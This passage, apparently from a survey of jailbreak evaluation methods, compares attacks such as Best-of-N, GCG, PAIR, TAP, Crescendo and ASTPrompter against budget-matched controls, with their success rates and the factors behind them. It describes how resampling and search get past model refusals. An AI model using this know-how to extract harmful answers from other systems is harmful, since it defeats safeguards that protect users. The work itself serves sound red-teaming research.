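The second row is the most useful comparison because Chouldechova and colleagues also used a classifier that Huang and colleagues had released. The figure in that row is close to the 83% that Huang and colleagues reported, but without the extreme temperature. Stricter scores on the same answers are much lower, so the classifier probably overstated the success of repeated requests in both experiments. Even so, repeating the requests alone raised the success rate from zero to between 42% and 50%, which is a large increase.

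It is also larger than any of the eight attacks in the same study achieved on this target. Under the Qwen3 judge, the best attack reached 30% and GCG reached 18%. Those attacks produced between one and 25 answers per request, so this comparison is unfair in the opposite direction. Nguyen and colleagues recommend running the plain request both once and with the attack's full budget, using the same generation settings.

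### Asking again with small changes

The simplest way to use many tries is to repeat a request word for word. Best-of-N changes each try slightly at random, for example by scrambling letters or adding odd capitals, but doesn't use earlier failures to guide later tries. With 10,000 tries per request, it obtained 89% of behaviours from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team read every answer that its automatic grader had flagged, so these figures are more trustworthy than most.

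The 78% reflects 10,000 tries as well as the random changes, so comparing it with the 0.6% for a single plain request would overstate the effect of the changes. Hughes and colleagues therefore also ran a control, sending each unaltered request 500 times at the same temperature of 1. The control rates below are approximate because they are derived from the ratios the paper reports.

| Target | Plain request, 500 tries (%) | Randomly changed request, 500 tries (%) | Ratio | Difference (points) |
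|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 24 | 3.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 56 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 68 | 3.5 | 49 |

The random changes clearly raise the success rate on all three models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full attack at 500 tries scores 67 points higher than a single plain request. Repetition alone accounts for about 19 of those points and the changes for the other 49 (the sum is off by one because of rounding). The changes add nearly as many points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet as on GPT-4o, although comparing ratios would make them seem six times as important on GPT-4o.

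Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that distinguished the successful changes, such as scrambled letters, from the unsuccessful ones. They concluded that the changes work by adding variety to the input, which makes the answers more varied. Their tests at temperature 0, where answers to the same request hardly vary, support this. Plain requests gained very little from 500 tries, but Best-of-N still worked, losing between 0.7 and 27.7 points on the text models compared with temperature 1.

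The prompts that the attack finds are often unreliable. When the team sent successful prompts another 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts produced a harmful answer an average of 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A prompt that succeeded once in a long run was partly lucky, so a tester should resample it in the same way before claiming that it works.

Someone with a fixed number of tries can write a new variant for each one or draw several answers from each variant. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied the number of variants and the number of answers per variant together on open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. In his model of the results, extra answers at first help as much as extra variants. Later they help less, because a variant with almost no chance of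 success will keep failing however often the target answers it. By his estimates, this happens after roughly six answers per variant for one small Qwen model and eight or nine for a larger one.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N as a stronger control than plain repetition for anyone introducing a new jailbreak. It suits that purpose because its changes to the prompt are random and take no skill. An attacker model that writes 500 prompts should be able to beat 500 random misspellings, and if it can't, its skill at rewording has added nothing at that budget. But random changes are already a modest attack, so they can't replace the plain request as a measure of what the target does without an attack.

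### What an equal budget means

All these comparisons count answers from the target, which makes sense if a provider limits the number of queries or watches for suspicious accounts. But a paying attacker is charged by the token, and queries can differ greatly in length, particularly if an attack fills the prompt with examples. Money is then the natural unit. Hughes and colleagues spent about $9 on a Best-of-N run against GPT-4o with 100 tries per request.

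Counting queries or answer tokens misses most of the computation in attacks such as GCG. GCG runs the target repeatedly to find out how each change to its string would affect the probability of a compliant opening, and most of those runs never produce an answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore measured attacks in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on the computer). They used a standard approximation that running a model forwards over some text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and running it backwards, to find out which changes would help, takes about four more.

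They then compared the cost of one optimisation step with the cost of one 256-token answer from the target:

| Attack | How it improves the prompt | Cost of one step, in answers |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model revises it | 35 |
| BEAST | It extends the prompt token by token and keeps the best versions | 45 |
| GCG | It swaps tokens using the target's internals | 92 |
| AutoDAN | It breeds and mutates a population of prompts | 322 |
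| REINFORCE-GCG | GCG, with a judge's scores as the goal | 392 |

Beyer and colleagues summarise this as needing up to two orders of magnitude (about 100 times) the resources, although two of the five attacks need over 300 times. PAIR's figure depends on the attacker model, which here had 13 billion parameters.

Accounting for this compute can reverse the result of a comparison. Beyer and colleagues tested five attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench requests, and scored the answers with a judge designed to reject empty or useless compliance. The table below gives some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the total compute as an equivalent number of answers, using their figure of 92 answers per GCG step.

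| Setup on Llama 3.1 8B | Answers drawn | Success rate (%) | Approximate computation, in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Plain request | 1,000 | 65 | 1,000 |
| GCG, 5 steps | 50 | 46 | 510 |
| GCG, 250 steps | 1 | 37 | 23,000 |
| GCG, 250 steps | 50 | 79 | 23,050 |

With 50 answers sampled for each, 250 steps of GCG score 33 points higher than the plain request, while five steps score no higher. If only one GCG answer is sampled, as in the usual evaluation, 50 plain requests score higher than GCG with a tiny fraction of the computation. A thousand plain requests come within 14 points of the best GCG result with about one twenty-third of the computation.

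The most relevant unit depends on the attacker. Someone attacking a commercial service through its public interface cares about queries and money, and can't run GCG on it directly. Someone with a copy of the weights can draw unlimited answers, so computation matters more. Elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how many answers it can generate in parallel, and Beyer and colleagues caution that their savings in computation save time only with efficient batching. A tester can easily record all of these units and should say which one the comparison holds equal.

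When Beyer and colleagues let existing attacks draw more answers, success rates rose by up to 37 points with the same amount of computation. The ranking of the targets also changed. After 250 steps of GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer (a 20% success rate against 37%) but less safe with 50 (87% against 79%).

### What optimisation changes in the answers

Beyer and colleagues sampled many answers to every intermediate prompt in their attack runs to see how the target's behaviour changed as an attack progressed. The judge's scores tended to form two or three clusters, corresponding to refusals, answers that complied but were irrelevant or incomplete, and harmful answers.

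As GCG ran, the target refused less often, but the answers it did give were about as likely to be harmful at the end as at the beginning. REINFORCE-GCG showed much the same pattern, even though it rewards harmfulness as scored by a judge, while GCG rewards only an agreeable opening. Beyer and colleagues have no explanation for the similarity.

This means GCG mainly raises *p* by removing refusals. Its advantage over the plain request should be largest on a target that refuses almost everything and smaller on one that sometimes complies, because repeating the plain request will eventually work on that target anyway.

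When Beyer and colleagues compared later prompts with the first prompt of the same run, at 50 answers each, only GCG's had clearly improved, and PAIR's to a lesser extent. AutoDAN had little room to improve on two of the targets because its hand-written templates already worked so well. Beyer and colleagues suspected that much of PAIR's success comes from getting another answer at every step. They didn't test R2D2, where either better prompts or extra tries could explain PAIR's success, but their results make it harder to assume that the revisions were the main cause.

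### Forecasting many tries from a few

Matching an attack's budget can take a lot of compute. Running 160 plain requests 10,000 times each means generating and judging 1.6 million answers. Several groups have instead tried to predict ASR@*N* from shorter runs.

Hughes and colleagues noticed that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of tries, *N*, which is a straight line on log-log axes. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 tries of Best-of-N and extended it to the full run, which was 10,000 tries for text. The predictions were off by 4.6 points on average and were consistently too low for targets that ended with high success rates.

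Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the chances of the individual behaviours. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. A small *α* means that many behaviours have a chance very close to zero. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives a failure rate that shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*α*) once *N* is large. If the tester has measured ASR@*n*, the prediction for a larger *N* is therefore

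$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The tester estimates *α* from the number of successes for each behaviour. If 100 tries obtain 60% of behaviours and *α* is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should leave 40% × (1/10)^0.4, or about 16%, unobtained, a success rate of about 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested their prediction method on Best-of-N's random changes and two trained attackers, with two targets and two judges. From 100 tries per behaviour, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 points. Simply putting each behaviour's observed rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gave an error of 12.04 points. For the random changes on GPT-4.1 mini, under one of the judges, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%. Their method predicted 89.4%, and the simpler calculation predicted 77.2%.

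The shortcut fails mainly because it assigns zero probability to behaviours that never succeeded in the short run. A behaviour with a one-in-a-thousand chance per try will usually show no success in 100 tries, but it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000. Fitting a Beta distribution accounts for such behaviours by using the ones that rarely succeeded to estimate how many there are.

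The method is also least reliable here, because 100 tries provide very little information about chances that small. Biroli fitted several statistical models to runs with up to 100 variants on two Qwen models, then checked them against runs with up to 10,000. He found that the exponent kept rising with *N*, whereas a Beta distribution implies that it settles at *α*. Beyond the range of the fit, the Beta method's predictions of the remaining failure rate were typically off by a factor of about 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on the other. His own method, which assumes a different shape for the smallest chances, was off by a factor of about 1.2 on both. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 variants, so the difference matters most for long extrapolations.

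Feng and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how plain requests would do with as much computation as 250 steps of GCG. On Llama 3.1 8B, the failure rate for plain requests fell from 54% at 50 answers to 35% at 1,000, which corresponds to an *α* of about 0.14. Extending that to 23,000 answers, which would match GCG's computation, gives a success rate of about 78%, close to GCG's 79%. GCG therefore adds 33 points when both get 50 answers but, on this estimate, almost nothing when both get the same computation. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of 23 from only two measurements, and nobody has tested the formula on plain requests, so the 78% could easily be wrong by several points in either direction. A rising exponent like the one Biroli found would make it higher.

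Forecasts of this kind predict what the judge will accept, including its mistakes. In Biroli's data, one judge flagged 4.4% of the answers from the smaller Qwen model and another flagged 0.3%. When he checked a sample by hand without seeing the labels, he agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. A judge that wrongly accepts one refusal in a hundred would have a 98% chance of accepting at least one in 392 refusals. A control with thousands of tries therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a control with one.

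## Elaborate prompting and search with an untuned attacker

HarmBench's figures cannot show whether PAIR succeeded on R2D2 because it revised its prompts or because it made more attempts, and the same uncertainty applies to any search procedure. The control for this gives the same attacker the same number of target queries but makes each attempt independent, so the attacker never sees the target's answers or the judge's scores.

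### How search procedures spend their tries

PAIR runs several streams in parallel. In each stream, the attacker revises its prompt after every failure, using the previous prompt, the target's answer and the judge's score. A run with 30 streams of three rounds makes up to 90 target queries, 30 of which use first prompts written without feedback. The control for this run is 90 first prompts with no revisions.

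TAP builds a tree of prompts by writing several variants of each prompt, discarding those that have drifted off topic before sending them to the target, and carrying only the best-scoring ones to the next level. *PQR* (2026) uses four variants per prompt, four survivors per level and three levels, so one starting point leads to at most 4 + 16 + 16 = 36 target queries. A good control keeps the off-topic filter, since it needs no output from the target. In this control, the attacker writes prompts independently, the filter removes the off-topic ones, and the rest are sent to the target until the same 36 queries have been used.

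A multi-turn attack spreads its request over a conversation. Because the target sees the earlier messages, the attacker can start with a harmless topic and move gradually to the real one. The attack's budget covers turns, retries after a refusal and new conversations. The matching control makes one single-message attempt for each answer the target gave. A tester can also replay conversations planned in advance, which keeps the gradual approach without letting the attacker react to the answers.

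Some agents instead choose from a library of known attack methods, usually guided by a record of what has worked before. The control for these agents picks methods at random from the same library, with the same budget and no record.

### Removing the feedback from PAIR

According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which presents PAIR as its designers' own proposal, the method "critically relies" on the exchange between attacker and target. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *LIAR*, tested this by taking the exchange away. They used GPT-3.5 as the target, Mixtral as the attacker and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, as the judge, and spent 90 attempts per behaviour in two ways:

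| How PAIR spent 90 attempts | Behaviours obtained (%) | Success ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 streams, 3 rounds each | 98.78 | 7.21 |
| 90 first prompts, no refinement | 92.68 | 6.52 |

Refinement added 6.1 points. Beetham and colleagues conclude that most of PAIR's success comes from sampling many prompts, which favours their own method, LIAR, because it samples from an untuned GPT-2 without refinement. The conclusion holds for this target, but independent prompts missed only 7.32% of behaviours, so refinement had very little room to improve the result. It recovered about five-sixths of the behaviours they missed.

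Both rates fit a test set of 82 behaviours, which would mean 81 successes with refinement and 76 without it. Even if refinement gained five behaviours and lost none, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in sixteen (counting splits in either direction). The success ratio, apparently the share of single attempts that worked, also barely changed. The ablation is good evidence that 90 prompts from Mixtral are enough to break GPT-3.5 on nearly every behaviour tested, but it is weak evidence of how refinement affects a target that resists.

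Newer targets resist more, and most successes against them also come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of its 670 against Fable 5.1, and the yield had fallen sharply by the third step. The study concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 was PAP, which rewords a request persuasively and doesn't iterate.

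However, early successes don't prove that refinement is useless, because independent tries also produce fewer new successes each time. Suppose a prompt has a one-in-two chance of eliciting each of 50 behaviours and a one-in-twenty chance for each of another 50. Independent prompts would then elicit about 28 behaviours on the first try, 15 more on the second and 9 more on the third. The easy behaviours are usually elicited first, so mostly hard ones remain, whether or not the attacker has learned anything. Only a control with the same number of queries can show whether the later steps did better than independent prompts.

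Comparing two search procedures also doesn't show how much either one adds over an untuned model. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave PAIR and TAP the same Mixtral attacker and ten target queries per request. Over five open-weight models and 100 AdvBench requests, TAP's success rate averaged 72.6% and PAIR's 58.8%. Part of TAP's lead may come from work that the query limit doesn't count, such as writing and filtering prompts it never sends. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted calls to every language model involved. On Llama 3.1 70B, TAP made 762 calls per test case and PAIR made 26, and both succeeded 60% of the time.

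Tan and colleagues' attack, JSB, averaged 84.4% in the same test. Its judge rates each answer on several dimensions, including specificity and completeness, and the attacker then works on the weaker of those two or switches to another approach from a preset list. JSB also runs six threads that start from different approaches on the list. If the threads take turns, six of the ten queries are first prompts, and the varied starting points could account for much of JSB's lead. The main comparison doesn't test an attacker that uses the same list without feedback.

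### Two opposite results from 2026

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, did run independent sampling next to PAIR and TAP. The paper is mainly about an attacker that keeps training during the attack, but its baselines all use frozen weights. The attacker was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a small chat model, and each method had 120 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench behaviours. These are the results for the version of the attacker without attack training or a rewriting template:

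| Target | One attempt (%) | PAIR (%) | TAP (%) | Independent prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.5 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 49.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.0 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.5 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 |

Independent prompts did better on every target, by 8 to 42 points. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that passing feedback through the attacker's context is less effective than updating its weights.

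Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found the opposite in an experiment they ran before training GPT-Red. Their attacker was a frozen internal model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The target, a GPT-5-series model, had an instruction from its developer or operator, and the attacker had to write a lower-priority message that made the target break it. Tasks of this kind include keeping a PIN secret. In one arm, the attacker made *N* independent attempts. In the other, it queried the target *N* times in sequence and could study each result before trying again. Both arms counted a task as broken if any attempt worked. Querying in sequence had a higher success rate for the same number of queries, and the gap widened as *N* grew. The paper plots this result but doesn't state the rates.

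The two experiments differ in almost everything, so several explanations are possible.

The PAIR and TAP figures in the table look wrong. On Llama 3 8B, TAP with 120 attempts did slightly worse than a single attempt. Across all twelve combinations of attacker and target, PAIR or TAP did worse than the single attempt in four. That should hardly happen if any success in 120 attempts counts. It could easily happen if only one final prompt from the search counts, and Hu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the prompt they scored for PAIR and TAP.

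The choice can matter a good deal. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. When they scored only the prompt that this judge ranked highest, better judges gave higher success rates. When they counted any success in 25 tries, the rate stayed nearly constant. A weak inner judge can therefore make a search look bad even when the search found prompts that work.

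Results from Tan and colleagues also suggest that Hu's figures are too low. With ten queries against GPT-4.1 mini, they measured 39% for PAIR and 67% for TAP, whereas the table above shows 11.0% and 14.5% after 120 attempts. Tan and colleagues used different requests and a larger attacker, which may explain some of the gap.

The attacker, Qwen2.5 7B, is much smaller than a frontier model and has had refusal training. In two cases that Hu and colleagues describe, it began by refusing to write the attack, and all 120 independent attempts failed. OpenAI's attacker had no such tendency to refuse. Qwen's instructions were also harder to follow under PAIR and TAP than under independent sampling. The sampling prompt asks only for one adversarial prompt, while the PAIR and TAP prompt runs to several hundred words, with worked examples and a required output format. The comparison therefore changed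 both the instructions and the feedback, and a model this small may have handled the longer instructions badly.

An attacker gains from feedback only if it can work out what went wrong. Panfilov and colleagues offer some evidence that small models can't do much with a score. When they swapped the judge that gave the scores, more accurate scores didn't lead either of their attackers, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B, to write better prompts. But the attackers also saw the target's answers and may have learned from those.

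OpenAI's attacker had far more information and tools. Its harness could return the target's full sequence of actions, the target's token probabilities and comments from judge models. The attacker could use a terminal to edit saved prompts or generate them with code. Its advantage over independent attempts therefore reflects all of these resources as well as its ability to see earlier answers. The attacker also reasons over a growing record, so the two methods may use different amounts of computation even when they make the same number of queries.

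The target alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results, since independent prompts beat refinement against four quite different models in Hu's experiment, while refinement did slightly better against GPT-3.5 in Beetham's. The task could matter more, because an attacker learns something about how a model applies a formatting rule when the model breaks half of it, but learns much less from a stock refusal of a harmful request. Neither paper ran both kinds of task with the same attacker.

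The evidence suggests that feedback helps an attacker that is willing to attack and able to interpret it, and that the PAIR and TAP figures in *Red-TTT* understate both methods. These conclusions are inferred from mismatched experiments. A direct test would run OpenAI's comparison with a weak and a strong attacker on the same tasks, count any success in both arms, and give both arms the same instructions and tools.

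### How much comes from the attacker's general ability

The attacker model can matter more than the search procedure. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on the first 50 HarmBench behaviours, using PAIR, TAP, PAP and the multi-turn attack Crescendo. They allowed up to 25 tries and judged every answer afterwards with the HarmBench classifier.

To keep refusals from distorting the comparison, they first fine-tuned all 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples. This removed the models' reluctance without teaching them to attack, so they still count as untuned here. But a tester who uses an off-the-shelf chat model probably won't match their results.

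An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The rank correlation was above 0.84. For any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models' scores:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR})=k\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]+b,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

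Here *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores, expressed as fractions, and ASR is the highest success rate among the four attacks for that pair. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so the fitted line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages. The median fit across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

For a target that scores 50%, the formula predicts these success rates:

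| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score (%) | Predicted success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9 |
| 50 | 31 |
| 62 (about the strongest attacker in the study) | 51 |

Replacing the weakest of these attackers with the strongest adds 42 points with the same attack methods and number of tries. Refinement added 6 points in Beetham's ablation. The ratio of the two figures isn't meaningful, because they come from different targets and the ablation had little room to show a gain. But if a new search procedure comes with a better attacker model, the model could account for its whole lead.

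Crescendo may be an example of this. Its original reported results were strong, with GPT-4 as the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues gave all the methods the same attackers and query budget, Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, although it did better on some of the more robust targets. They attribute its original success to GPT-4.

Llama 2 in three sizes and the first Llama 3 8B are exceptions to the curve. They resisted attacks much better than their test scores would predict, probably because of heavier safety training, and the median fit leaves them out. MMLU-Pro is only a proxy for skill at attacking. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the social-science questions than on the scientific and technical ones, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion draws on similar abilities. The correlation can't establish this, because models that do well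 in one area tend to do well in the others.

The study also doesn't show why capable attackers succeed. They may write better first prompts, or they may learn more from feedback. The study didn't include a condition with independent attempts, which could have distinguished between these possibilities and would have tested the leading explanation for the disagreement between OpenAI and Hu.

### Conversations

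Reported success rates are often much higher for multi-turn attacks than for single messages. In *AutoAdv* (2025), attacks of up to five turns succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 35% for single-turn attacks. *AutoAdv* attributes the gain to the way a conversation adapts and builds up, but five turns also produce five answers from the target. Five independent single-turn tries would reach 88% if every behaviour had a 35% chance per try, but only 35% if some behaviours always worked and the rest never did. The two published rates are therefore consistent with either a large effect of conversation or none.

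*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows a fairer comparison by giving each multi-turn method one conversation of at most five turns and adjusting the single-turn methods to make roughly as many calls to the target.

The most thorough study of what drives these attacks is by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts and ran them on 159 HarmBench behaviours, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, then with ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the answers with three judges and counted only the successes on which all three agreed. For GPT-5 the results were:

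| Attack | Original settings, own judge (%) | Ten interactions, own judge (%) | Ten interactions, all three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |

X-Teaming, which uses several cooperating agents to plan and revise its conversations, led Crescendo by 32.5 points under the original settings. With equal limits, the lead shrank to 7.0 points, so most of the apparent advantage came from a larger search. The lead was 6.9 points when all three judges had to agree. On the other three targets, Crescendo led when both attacks had the same limits and judges.

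Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and swapped one part at a time. Changing the message writer lowered success the most. Changing the rules for revising a failed message, and for deciding when to retry or start over, made a moderate difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming did best, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because both write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. But the message writers also differ in their instructions, so a tester would have to run Crescendo's writer with the replies hidden to isolate the effect of reading them.

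Better use of feedback helped in one experiment. A hybrid of Crescendo's message writer and X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 targets. With the budget controlled, it led Crescendo by more than 20 points on several of them. Crescendo also revises and retries, so this shows that some ways of reacting to failure work better than others, but not how much reacting adds over starting afresh.

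Planning a different strategy for each conversation added less. X-Teaming draws up a list of strategies and uses a new one on each run. Zhang and colleagues compared this with running Crescendo's single strategy repeatedly at a temperature of 1.2, so that the conversations differed only by chance. Both versions used the same rules for revising and retrying. The repeated strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the list of strategies eventually caught up. Resampling thus provided as much useful variety as planning, much as random misspellings did for Best-of-N. All of the arms were conversations, though, so the study doesn't show how well the same number of single messages would have worked.

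### Agents with a library of methods

Zhou and colleagues' AutoRedTeamer chooses among whole attack methods. It starts with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR and a collection of hand-written jailbreaks. A second agent reads recent papers and adds eight more, some taken from the papers and some invented by combining their ideas. For each request, the system looks up similar past cases, checks which methods and combinations have worked, and picks what to apply next.

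On Llama 3.1 70B it succeeded 82% of the time with about 14 model calls per test case, after 82 calls spent on building the library. PAIR alone reached 60%. The team then varied the contents of the library:

| Library | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| All methods | 82 |
| Only those the agent added | 78 |
| Only the four human-devised attacks | 75 |

(The paper's text gives 86% for the full library in one place, but its tables both have 82%.)

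Adding the agent's methods to the human ones adds 7 points, and adding the human methods to the agent's adds 4. Either set alone achieves most of the combined score, so the two must largely succeed on the same behaviours. Some of the 7 points may come simply from having twelve methods to try instead of four.

This ablation changes which methods the agent can choose from but keeps the selection process the same. It has no arm that picks methods at random from the full library with the same number of calls, so its results can't show how much of the 82% comes from the methods and how much from the memory that selects them. It also has no arm with an empty library, where the same model writes its own attacks. The Shapley calculation needs the rate from that arm as its starting point. If the model reached 70% without a library, the full library would add 12 points, and if it reached 30%, the library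 would add 52.

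## Attackers fine-tuned on examples or preferences

AutoRedTeamer and the other systems that rely on prompting and search don't change the attacker's weights. Because fine-tuning does, its control is the checkpoint that training started from, run against the same target with the same number of tries. Hardy and colleagues include a control of this kind in their main results for ASTPrompter, the attacker they trained, but the paper's headline figure uses a different baseline.

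### An attacker that steers harmless text

ASTPrompter's target is a base model, so the attacker doesn't have to get past refusals. Each run starts with a harmless Reddit post. The attacker continues the text, the target continues from there, and the two alternate for three turns. A safety classifier gives each passage a probability of being unsafe, and the attack succeeds when the target's part scores above 0.5. In the main experiment, both models start as Llama 3.1 8B.

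Hardy and colleagues also want the attacker's text to be text that the target might have written itself. Their argument is that an unsafe continuation matters more if ordinary use could lead to it, and that unnatural prompts are easy to filter out. The reward therefore has three terms:

$$R=\alpha\,u(d)+\zeta\,u(a,d)+\gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(a\mid s)}{|a|}$$

*s* is the text so far, *a* is what the attacker adds and *d* is the target's continuation. The classifier's score *u* appears twice, once for the target's words alone and once for both models' words combined, because two passages that are harmless separately can be unsafe together. The last term is the average log-probability that the target assigns to each token of the attacker's text. It falls as perplexity rises, and *γ* sets its weight.

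The attacker learns from pairs. It writes two continuations of the same text, the target responds to both, and the one with the higher reward wins. Each continuation then becomes the start of a new pair, so three turns produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs. Training uses Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which minimises

$$\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(w\mid s)}{p_0(w\mid s)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(l\mid s)}{p_0(l\mid s)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right]^2$$

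where *w* is the winner, *l* the loser, *p_θ* the attacker in training and *p*₀ the checkpoint it started from. The loss is zero when training has raised the winner's log-probability, relative to the loser's, by exactly 1/(2*β*). Going further increases the loss again, which limits how far the attacker drifts from ordinary language. The updated attacker then writes the next batch of pairs, so the training data keep up with its improvement.

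Two controls start from the same model. For the supervised fine-tuning control, the team trained Llama to imitate RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 prompts known to draw toxic text. This attacker trained for the same 10,000 steps as ASTPrompter but never saw how the target responded. In the "No tuning" control, an untuned Llama is both attacker and target. Since a base model only continues text, the target is in effect continuing a Reddit post by itself. The run therefore measures both the target's base rate and the untuned attacker's success.

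### Fifteen times or five

The other two baselines are BAD, a set of human-written attempts to provoke chatbots, and AdvPrompter, a trained attacker from Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024).

| Attacker | Target's text unsafe (%) | Both models' text together unsafe (%) | Log perplexity of the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0 | 57.1 | 3.667 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.4 | 19.0 | 3.527 |
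| Untuned | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.067 |
| AdvPrompter | 5.7 | 13.0 | 4.415 |
| BAD | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.275 |

Hardy and colleagues report a success rate up to 5.27 times that of the best baseline, which is ASTPrompter's 39.0% divided by the 7.4% for supervised fine-tuning. Against the untuned control, the ratio is 15 and the difference is 36.4 points, which is how much the whole training procedure added to Llama. The 31.6-point difference from supervised fine-tuning measures how much better it is to train on the target's responses than to imitate a collection of toxic prompts. It doesn't measure what preference training adds on top of imitation, because ASTPrompter didn't start from the supervised model.

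The two kinds of training may also overlap. An earlier version of ASTPrompter replaced some of its training pairs with pairs built from RealToxicityPrompts so that the attacker saw enough toxic text. The revised paper's appendix still lists a probability of 0.5 for this replacement. If the final attacker was trained that way, some of its 36.4 points came from human-written examples.

In the abstract of the published version, Hardy and colleagues report different numbers again, with ASTPrompter's success rate at 5.1 times the baseline's and its inputs 2.1 times more likely. No single baseline in the table gives both figures. ASTPrompter's average unsafe probability, 0.425, is 5.1 times the BAD row's 0.084, while the factor of 2.1 matches the perplexity of the AdvPrompter row.

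The citations in those two rows are also swapped, probably by mistake. The AdvPrompter row cites the paper that introduced BAD, and the BAD row cites Paulus and colleagues. The swap doesn't affect the three rows that matter for assigning credit.

A more serious limitation is that every result comes from one random seed, and another training run could have produced a noticeably better or worse attacker. Two tables report the average unsafe probability for a Llama attacker against a Llama target, but the first gives 0.425 and the second 0.227. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from another setting of *γ* or another training run. The untuned control averaged 0.062, so training added 0.363 by the first table and 0.165 by the second.

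The attacker's own text accounts for some of the success. The classifier flags 57.1% of ASTPrompter's exchanges when it scores both models' text together, compared with 39.0% when it scores the target's text alone. Hardy and colleagues found that the attacker often introduced divisive political topics, sexual content or profanity. Base models are trained to continue text in the same style, so a target that continues an ugly passage is a weaker finding than one that turns a harmless conversation unsafe.

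### The price in likelihood

Hardy and colleagues describe the increase in perplexity as small, since ASTPrompter's log perplexity is within 0.6 of the untuned model's. This difference is per token, so it compounds. A gap of 0.6 makes each token about 1.8 times less likely on average, and a 20-token passage less likely by a factor of *e*^(0.6 × 20), or about 160,000. ASTPrompter's prompts are fluent and more natural than those of AdvPrompter or BAD, but the target would rarely write them unprompted. The untuned control's 2.6% is still the best estimate of how often the target goes wrong in this setting without an attacker.

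Most of that increase in log perplexity also occurs without preference training. Supervised fine-tuning raised log perplexity by 0.46 and success by only 4.8 points. Compared with the supervised model, ASTPrompter's log perplexity is 0.14 higher and its success is 31.6 points higher.

When Hardy and colleagues varied *γ*, higher attack success came with higher perplexity. But within each method's output, the more natural prompts succeeded more often. Both can be true because rewarding success alone pushes the attacker as a whole towards less natural text, while the least natural individual prompts still tend to fail.

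A tester can treat the likelihood of an attacker's text as another part of the budget. If one attacker succeeds more often but writes much less natural text, the comparison should either hold perplexity roughly equal or report both success rate and perplexity, as the ASTPrompter table does.

### Attacker or target

The paper's second table pairs four trained attackers with four frozen targets. The entries below are the average unsafe probability of the target's text:

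| Attacker ("Adversary") | Llama 3.1 8B as target | Mistral 7B as target | Qwen 7B as target | TinyLlama as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
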